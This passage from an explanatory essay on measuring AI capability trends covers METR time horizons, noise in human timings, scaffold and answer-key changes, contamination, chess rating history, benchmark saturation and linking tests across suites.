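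Barry also fitted a version of the model in which every AI system has the same slope, and its results give the larger correction some support. This version predicted success on unseen task families best. It gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes before the noise correction and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The two versions' estimates differed by more than three hours before the correction but by no more than 15 minutes after it.

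A correction that shortens only the latest horizons slows the recent trend. Horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Cutting the final horizon by 36% removes 0.64 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 9% over that whole period and by 27% over the last three doublings alone. Noise in task lengths is therefore a minor problem for the trend since GPT-4 but a serious one for claims that progress sped up in late 2025 and early 2026.

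### From human time to AI difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times would not guarantee that equal steps in length are equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes that they are, so that each doubling of human time reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used an item response model, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together. In simplified form, system $j$'s odds of success on a task of length $t$ are

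$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability and $f$ converts human time into AI difficulty. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls.

They found that the curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is on average only slightly harder for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

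A flat stretch can distort a trend even when ability improves steadily. In a hypothetical system family, ability rises by one unit every six months. Difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time on most tasks, but by only 0.2 units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon needs 3.9 doublings to cross that stretch, which takes less than five months instead of the normal 23. A chart in hours would show a sudden acceleration and then a slowdown.

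METR's published curve has no such jump because its straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, plotted on a suitable scale, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on this suite better than it measures human time, the quantity on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

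The curve predicted success on unseen task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era, and the curve moved some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the correction affects the middle of the chart more than its recent end.

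The longest tasks in the existing data take about 30 hours, so the data can't show how difficulty changes with human working time beyond that point. If difficulty levels off between a day and a week, horizons could jump from one to the other with little gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, the trend could appear to stall. Anyone who adds longer tasks should plot estimated difficulty against human time before extending the trend line.

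Human time may be a much poorer measure of difficulty for AI outside METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. To avoid new human timings, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating each task's difficulty from AI results and converting that into a predicted human time. This would be far cheaper than paying specialists, but it needs a reliable conversion. Where the curve is flat, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes have nearly the same AI difficulty, so the method would have little basis for telling them apart.

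## Keeping the scoring rules and the scale fixed

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores, because one allows more attempts, better tools or more time per task. If these conditions become more generous over the years, a trend series rises even when the models don't improve. A curator should hold these conditions constant, or at least record them with every score.

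| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempts | How many the system gets per task, and whether one success is enough |
| Tools | Web search, code execution and the software libraries available |
| Computing effort | Limits on text and time, and the model's reasoning setting |
| Scaffold | The version of the software around the model, and the exact prompt |
| Answer key | Its version, and which tasks changed since the last one |
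| Human reference group | Who the people were, when they took part and how many there were |

Epoch AI publishes most of this for FrontierMath, its benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the full prompt. A model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, with a listed set of mathematical libraries. It can use up to a million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, but must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Even with this limit fixed, a newer model may use many more tokens than an older one did.

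Fixed conditions can also handicap newer models, which may depend on tools the original test didn't allow. A curator can therefore plot two lines, one for scores under the original conditions and one for scores under the best conditions available at each date. The second line measures the models together with everything people have built around them.

### How many attempts count

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If any of five attempts may count, the chance of success is

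$$1-(1-0.3)^5 = 0.83$$

The reported score rises from 30% to 83% with no change in the system. The time horizon also rises, because a system with five independent attempts reaches 50% on tasks where a single attempt succeeds 13% of the time. At METR's average slope of 0.87, those tasks are about nine times as long as the single-attempt horizon. That is a little over three doublings, or about 21 months of progress at METR's original pace of one doubling every 207 days.

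Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, five attempts at each task still give 30%. A result from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* falls between this case and independence. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in OpenAI's web app and six on Epoch's usual scaffold. It solved eight (17%) at least once, whereas two independent attempts with a 12.5% chance on every problem would have given about 23%.

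The higher success rate from allowing several attempts is meaningful when the user can tell which answer is correct. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can run five attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who can't recognise a correct answer gets the single-attempt rate.

### Changing the testing software

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much the change mattered, METR ran five models on its original tasks with both.

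| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

All these changes are well within the confidence intervals, but that is a weak test because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the tasks here were the same. So METR also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The other three differences could be due to chance.

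The horizon doubled 5.0 times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 when measured with Vivaria, and 5.5 times with Inspect, so the choice of software would change the doubling time over this period by about a tenth. That estimate may be too high, because o3's earlier disadvantage disappeared when METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on its enlarged suite. There, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

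### Revising the answer key

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest level, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

If correct answers to all 19 of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect system could have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4. A system able to solve half of the problems would have scored 31% on the old version and 50% on the new one. A chart that joined the two scores would show a 19-point gain even though the system had not improved.

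The best repair is to rescore the old outputs with the corrected answer key. This is easy for FrontierMath because each answer is a short Python function whose result a program can check. Rescoring works only if the correction changed the answer but not the question. If the question changed, the model has to answer the new version.

If the old outputs are lost, an analyst can still put bounds on the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in a single run. The revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and we assume they include all 12 corrected problems. Without knowing which six it solved, we can say only that its revised score is between 0 and 18 out of 41, or 0 to 44%. At the low end, all six successes were on problems that Epoch removed or corrected. At the high end, all six were on unchanged problems, and it also answered all 12 corrected problems correctly.

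Results for individual problems narrow the range. If five of the six successes were on unchanged problems, the revised score is between 12% and 41%. The score on the 29 unchanged problems is then exactly 5 out of 29, or 17%, and an analyst can compare it with newer models' scores on the same problems. Epoch keeps the old results on a separate page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which makes such comparisons easier.

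METR's January revision needed new runs. It changed the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily exploit it.

### When test tasks become public

Even if its tasks and scoring rule stay the same, a benchmark can start to measure memory as well as ability, because a model trained after a task and its solution become public may remember the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a benchmark, and half of the tasks are public. The next model is no more capable, but it remembers the solutions to half of the public tasks. It still scores 40% on the private tasks but 70% on the public ones, so its overall score rises to 55%.

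METR can check for this because most of its tasks are private. In the enlarged suite, 34 of 228 tasks have public solutions, including 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. The HCAST share, 18%, is lower than the one-third that Witkin gave for the whole collection. In the March 2026 note for METR that also examined noise in task lengths, Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

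Almost all of the fall came from the RE-Bench tasks, which involve improving machine learning code. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did especially well on other optimisation tasks, so Barry suspects the fall shows how strongly a few tasks can affect a horizon.

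That reading is plausible, but the check can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of long task on which Opus 4.6 is strong. The result therefore mixes any effect of exposure with a composition effect. Running both Opus models on new, private tasks of the same type would separate the two. Until then, the end of the series is uncertain by about three quarters of a doubling, which matters mainly for claims about the latest year.

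FrontierMath gives some evidence on the same question. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved, at least once, five of the 20 problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI can access (11%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped the model.

### A chess rating list that was too high

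The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess programs from 1984 to 2023 by playing them against one another. Several long-run charts of AI progress rely on its list, including Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The list uses Elo ratings, in which the expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, is

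$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The predicted result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 100 points to every program's rating changes none of the predictions for games between programs. Those games therefore can't show how programs compare with people. The SSDF set the level of its list using 337 tournament games that programs played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991.

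By 2000 that human reference group was badly out of date. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprints an August 2000 statement by the SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson. The best programs were no longer doing as well against people as their ratings implied, and Karlsson suggested that people might have learned how to play against computers. After comparing the list with recent games against rated humans, the SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six earlier cuts between 1985 and 1989, and the seven cuts total about 280 points.

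*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the top rating rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, so the cut in 2000 equaled two years of progress. The cut appears as a dip in a chart of the SSDF's published ratings, but someone seems to have removed the dip from the table of year-end leaders that later analysts used. *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), a forum post from December 1999, gives that program's rating as 2696, but the table has 2594 for the same year. AI Impacts says that it did not verify the table.

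Subtracting a constant from the list's ratings corrects their level but not their rate of growth. Sonas argued that gains against other programs overstate gains against people. Developers can play thousands of games against older programs and find weaknesses in their opening moves, which helps much less against a grandmaster. Sonas put the list's growth at about 70 points a year. In games against people, the top programs' performance rose from 2444 in 1995–97 to 2647 in 1998–2000 and by another 62 points in 2001–03, or about 44 points a year. Those figures come from a limited number of games, mostly against players below the top level. If they are right, correcting the list required scaling down its gains as well as subtracting a constant.

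More computing power also raised ratings on the list. In 2008, the SSDF moved to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. The top rating rose by about 300 points that year, partly because a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, also arrived. Grace separated the two causes by comparing the SSDF with rating lists that had not changed their hardware. Their jumps were about 120 points smaller, so the new hardware probably explains around 40% of the SSDF's jump.

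### Sudden abilities and strict scoring

A fixed scoring rule can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A chart of these scores stays near zero for a long period and then rises suddenly.

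Researchers had reported that some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that for arithmetic, much of the abruptness disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

Later work found that strict scoring only partly explains sudden rises in performance. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their error in predicting text during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that gave gradual credit. A sudden rise on a chart can therefore come from the scoring rule, the model or both, and an analyst needs at least two scoring rules to tell which.

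### Does any scale have equal steps?

Partial credit removes one source of distortion, but it doesn't guarantee that a 10-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. We need a scale that does, called an interval scale, to say how fast AI is improving or whether its progress is speeding up. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

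Lewis applies this objection to each of the main measures. Elo ratings have a consistent unit, the odds of winning, but it has little meaning outside contests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its unit by assuming that ability turns into benchmark scores along an S-shaped curve. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits Epoch's data about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864) but implies different gaps between models. Lewis thinks this choice affects only the details. The larger problem is the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, because without it the data determine little more than the order of the models.

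Progress can accelerate on one scale but not on another, even if both put results in the same order. A monotone transformation, such as the logarithm, stretches or squeezes a scale without changing the order of anything on it. A hypothetical horizon that doubles every six months accelerates on its original scale but rises at a constant rate on a logarithmic one.

| Months | Horizon in hours | Gain in hours | Doublings since the start | Gain in doublings |
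|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0 | |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Both columns rank the five systems identically, but progress accelerates sharply when measured in hours and not at all when measured in doublings. Lewis thinks doublings are closer to what people mean by ability. The time people need for a task grows roughly exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in hours.

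A bend in the logarithmic chart is open to the same objection, since doublings of task length are not equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed. Lewis suspects that uneven steps also produced the acceleration that appeared in 2024 in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that new models were trained to do. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If Lewis is right, the two series share a distortion, and their agreement is not independent evidence of an acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since older benchmarks may look less sharp only because most of the models tested are recent and score near the ceiling on them.

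### Hours and money as units

One reply to Lewis is that human time is already a meaningful unit. An hour is the same length anywhere on the scale, zero hours means no work, and employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, doubling the length of tasks a system can do is a real gain, whether or not the system is twice as intelligent.

Lewis answers that taking hours literally has strange results. METR estimated 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, so the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. But any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its previous value. A company's revenue can do this in a year, and money is still a good unit for revenue. The example is a good reason not to equate hours with intelligence, but it doesn't make hours meaningless.

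A more serious difficulty is that the hours on METR's axis do not measure work saved. Lewis notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers went from finding a slowdown of about 20% to finding a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. The number of hours also depends on whom METR times, as the gap between contractors and maintainers showed.

Economic measures avoid some of these problems, and Lewis considers them the least bad option. The amount a customer will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them. That amount also depends on competition, wages and how quickly firms adapt, so revenue can rise quickly while capability grows slowly, or the reverse. A narrower measure would be the cost of completing a fixed set of jobs to a standard that clients accept, with people and with AI. This measure has a clear unit,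 but it applies only to those jobs.

Some comparisons don't need a scale with equal steps. If one developer's model reaches a given score in January and another's reaches it in June, the second developer is five months behind at that score under any monotone transformation of the scale. The date when a system first passes a fixed threshold doesn't change either. But a claim that progress has accelerated compares the sizes of gains at different points on the scale, so it needs a stated unit, as in "the horizon on this suite now doubles in four months instead of seven."

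## Reading scores near the floor and the ceiling

Percentage scores can make steady progress look like an acceleration near the floor and a slowdown near the ceiling. Suppose every question on a test is equally hard, and a system's chance of answering correctly follows the S-shaped logistic curve from the time-horizon formula. A system whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%. If each new system is one unit better than the last, the next four score 73, 88, 95 and 98%, so the gains shrink from 23 points to 3. Four earlier systems, also one unit apart, would have scored 2, 5, 12 and 27%, with the gains growing each time.

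The logit transformation reverses the curve by replacing a score $p$ with the logarithm of its odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds transform turns the five scores from 50% to 98% into 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Failure rates show a similar pattern without logarithms. Over the last two steps, they fall from 12% to 5% and then to 2%, so each step removes more than half of the remaining failures.

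The logit can mislead too, because equal gains in ability produce equal gains in the logit only if all the questions are about equally hard. Suppose half of them are three units easier than the first system's ability and half are three units harder. Steady progress then gives scores of 50, 55, 63, 75 and 87%, but the logit rises by 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, so progress appears to accelerate. An item response model avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each question, but it requires results for individual questions, and developers often publish only the total.

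### Guessing and faulty questions

Few tests really run from 0 to 100%. MMLU, a test of broad knowledge from 2020, has four answer options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. As Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a system can't honestly score much above 93%. With a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$, the adjusted log-odds are

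$$\ln\frac{p-c}{d-p}$$

The table applies this to the MMLU scores that Lee gives, with $c$ = 25% and $d$ = 93.5%.

| Model | Score | Plain logit | Adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | −0.74 | −2.11 |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | −0.25 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 2.06 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 2.22 | 2.98 |

Both limits matter. Allowing for them more than doubles the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and also the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1.

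Scores rose by about 14 points a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, then by about 2 points a year up to GPT-4.1 in 2025. The rate fell by a factor of more than seven in points but only 2.5 in adjusted log-odds, so most of the apparent slowdown came from the scale. The remaining slowdown is hard to interpret because its size depends on the exact ceiling. If the ceiling were 95%, the factor would be 3.1.

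### When almost every task is solved

The logit correction for ceiling effects stops working when only a few failures remain. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the logit by 0.04. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70, and a perfect score has no finite logit. One lucky answer near the top can therefore look like a large gain in ability.

A perfect score suggests a lower limit on a system's ability but no upper limit. If a system answers 100 of 100 independent questions correctly, its true success rate is probably above 97%, since a system at 97% would do this only about 5% of the time. When a score is just below perfect, the remaining failures may come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, in which case fixing the test would raise the score more than improving the system would.

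### A study of sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They found many candidates in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and the scores of its five best models.

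Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, such as five models that all score about 20% on a very hard test, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of model might start to separate the scores again.

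To turn this into a number, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ by an estimate of its random error. With $n$ questions,

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Values of 0.7 or more are classed as high, and values of 0.9 or more as very high. The error formula has $\sqrt{n}$ in place of the usual $n$ because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with $n$ the largest would almost never count as saturated.

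That choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is 0.84, which is high. The usual formula would give 0.03, which is low, and ignoring the number of questions altogether would give 0.99.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered by using three top models instead of five, and then the two other treatments of $n$. The benchmarks kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, when the number of models changed, and only 18 to 23% did when the treatment of $n$ changed. Most moved to a neighbouring category.

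Under the main version of the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The sensitivity checks support the ranking much better than this count. The count also includes benchmarks where scores have merely stagnated, because the index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. If five models score between 20% and 22% on a 100-question test, the index is 0.99, although nearly 80% of the test is unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low.

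They found that older benchmarks were more often saturated, at 55% of those over five years old compared with 43% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Survivorship may have weakened the trend, because the team required an up-to-date leaderboard for every benchmark and at least five appearances for those it took from developers' reports. A benchmark that developers abandoned soon after it saturated could easily fail both requirements.

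Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result follows from the formula. In the example with scores of 92% and 88%, increasing the test from 400 questions to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.84 to 0.41 without any change in the models. So the result doesn't show that models take longer to master a large test. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because they measure small differences more precisely.

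Private test sets made no detectable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Keeping a test private stops models from memorising the answers, but a model that has learned to do the tasks will still reach the ceiling. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated either. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated even at comparable ages.

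### The upper edge of a time-horizon suite

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but every task suite has a longest task. As systems' horizons approach the length of that task, the confidence intervals widen because the suite has too few tasks that the systems fail. The horizons don't bunch together as percentage scores do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in that suite took about 30 hours.

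The problem was already visible in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's original pace of one doubling every 207 days, that interval covers two years of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

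With so few failures on long tasks, the horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. METR's software had made the slope too shallow by including a penalty equal to the slope squared. On 3 March 2026, METR gave the results 10,000 times more weight relative to the penalty, which now has no practical effect.

Curves that are too shallow exaggerate the horizons of strong models. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, a length at which the suite has plenty of data. If the true slope is 1, the model's 50% horizon is four times as long, or 8 hours. A fit through the same point with a slope of 0.9 puts the horizon at 9.3 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on only 20% of two-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is below two hours, and the shallower slope lowers it from 30 minutes to 26. This is why the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier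 ones less.

### Why a better record can lower the estimate

Correcting the penalty did not remove the sensitivity to slope. In the March 2026 note on METR's statistical choices, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

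The cause is how the fit treats surprising failures. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A failure that the curve gave a 1 in 1,000 chance counts ten times as much in the fit as one it gave an even chance. A shallower curve gives those short-task failures a higher probability, so the fit flattens the whole curve. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours to hold the curve down, so it falls to 50% at too long a task length. Once Barry removed the short-task failures, the curve could be steeper.

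Two points determine each curve, so the 50% and 80% horizons are enough to reconstruct both of them roughly.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real record | Predicted success, improved record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The improved record raises predicted success on tasks of up to about five and a half hours and lowers it on longer ones, even though the model's results on long tasks haven't changed. Both estimates of the horizon therefore depend partly on the assumption that failures on one-minute tasks are evidence about performance on 12-hour tasks.

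Barry tried several ways to weaken that link, such as giving all models the same slope, or capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, but the estimates generally stayed within METR's wide confidence interval. Other models' horizons changed less because they were further from the end of the suite.

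### Recognising the limit

A curator can usually spot these problems before a chart becomes useless. On an ordinary benchmark, the warning signs are that the top systems' scores differ by less than their random error and that a review of the remaining failures finds many faulty questions. On a time-horizon suite, the upper end of the confidence interval lies beyond the longest task, as it did when Opus 4.6's interval reached 66 hours. Removing one task or choosing another reasonable curve then changes the estimate by more than the gap between successive models. Any of these signs is a reason to stop interpreting small differences at the end of the series.

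The easiest response is to report a lower bound, which treats the result as censored, like the unfinished human attempts. A bound can be enough to answer a specific question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a suite that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it, so the post gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour instead of a single value. The suite's developers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the bottom of the range is already above that.

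Lower bounds are less useful for measuring the rate of progress. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is only slightly above the 4.9-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, so it is compatible with almost no improvement. Plotting lower bounds as if they were measurements creates the same false slowdown as a bounded score.

A stricter success rate shifts the measurement towards shorter tasks, which are more numerous. At METR's average slope of 0.87, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length roughly nine months after the 50% horizon does, so switching keeps the suite useful for that much longer. Existing runs are enough to calculate 80% horizons for earlier models, so the whole series can use the new rate. However, the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the shape of the curve, as Barry's factor of 2 shows.

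Measuring horizons at success rates much above 80% isn't practical with the existing tasks. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds on the curve from its real record and over four minutes on the curve from the improved one. METR says measuring a 99% horizon properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The cost of harder tasks

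Only harder tasks can restore an upper limit on what the best systems can do. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. Lee calculates that a single human baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers a minimum of $50 an hour. Four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000, and more if some attempts failed. Recruiting experienced programmers may be harder than paying them, since few can leave their jobs for a month.

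These costs grow with the horizon. If horizons double every four months, the human time needed to baseline a task at the frontier grows eightfold in a year. Esposito and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about expertise in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a question separates the best systems only if its difficulty is close to those systems' ability, and writing harder questions requires scarcer experts. But their model assumes the faster-than-proportional rise in cost, and their labour-market data come from micro1, a company that supplies this kind of expert work.

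Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months can be divided similarly. If that were fully true, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and longer tasks would add little to the measurement. Cotra thinks it probably isn't fully true, because people on a large project also need an understanding of the whole that written instructions don't capture. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

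According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added harder tasks, which METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In March, Cotra had guessed that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and the original suite could not have tested that.

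## Joining old and new tests into one series

When evaluators replace a saturated benchmark or add harder tasks, the old and new scores are not on the same scale. The same system might score 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one. Linking puts results from different tests on one scale. It requires tasks that appear in both tests or systems evaluated on both.

### Shared tasks and shared systems

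If an old suite and a new one share 20 tasks, systems that took different suites can be compared on those tasks. For example, a 2024 system that took only the old suite might pass 8 of the 20, and a 2026 system that took only the new suite might pass 14. The odds of success on these tasks would then have risen from 0.67 to 2.33, a gain of 1.25 in log-odds. The comparison leaves out the other tasks in each suite, so it doesn't matter that the new ones are harder.

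If the tests have no tasks in common, a system that took both can connect them. Suppose it scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. On the logistic curve, these scores are log-odds of 2 and −1, so the new test is 3 units harder if both tests separate systems equally sharply. A later system that scores 73% on the new test, or log-odds of 1, would then have log-odds of 4 on the old one. That is a score of 98%, so close to the maximum that the old test could hardly have measured the system's ability.

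Without any overlap between the old and new data, better systems can't be distinguished from easier tests. If 2024 systems average 50% on the old test and 2026 systems average 50% on the new one, ability and difficulty may both have risen by 3 units, or neither may have changed. Each predicted score depends only on ability minus difficulty, so adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty in the 2026 group changes none of the predictions, however much data each group contains.

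A weak overlap is only a little better. If a shared system scores 0% on the new test, we learn that the test is hard, but not how hard. Even with the well-placed system in the example, the estimate has some chance error. With 100 tasks in each test, the standard error of the estimated 3-unit difference is about 0.4, and it grows to about 0.8 over a chain of four such links.

Longer tests and more shared systems (those scored on both tests) reduce chance error, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of shared systems. If developers trained these systems heavily for the old test, the systems' scores on it overstate their general ability. The new test then looks harder than it is, later systems look stronger than they are, and the estimated trend is too steep.

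### The 1986 reading anomaly

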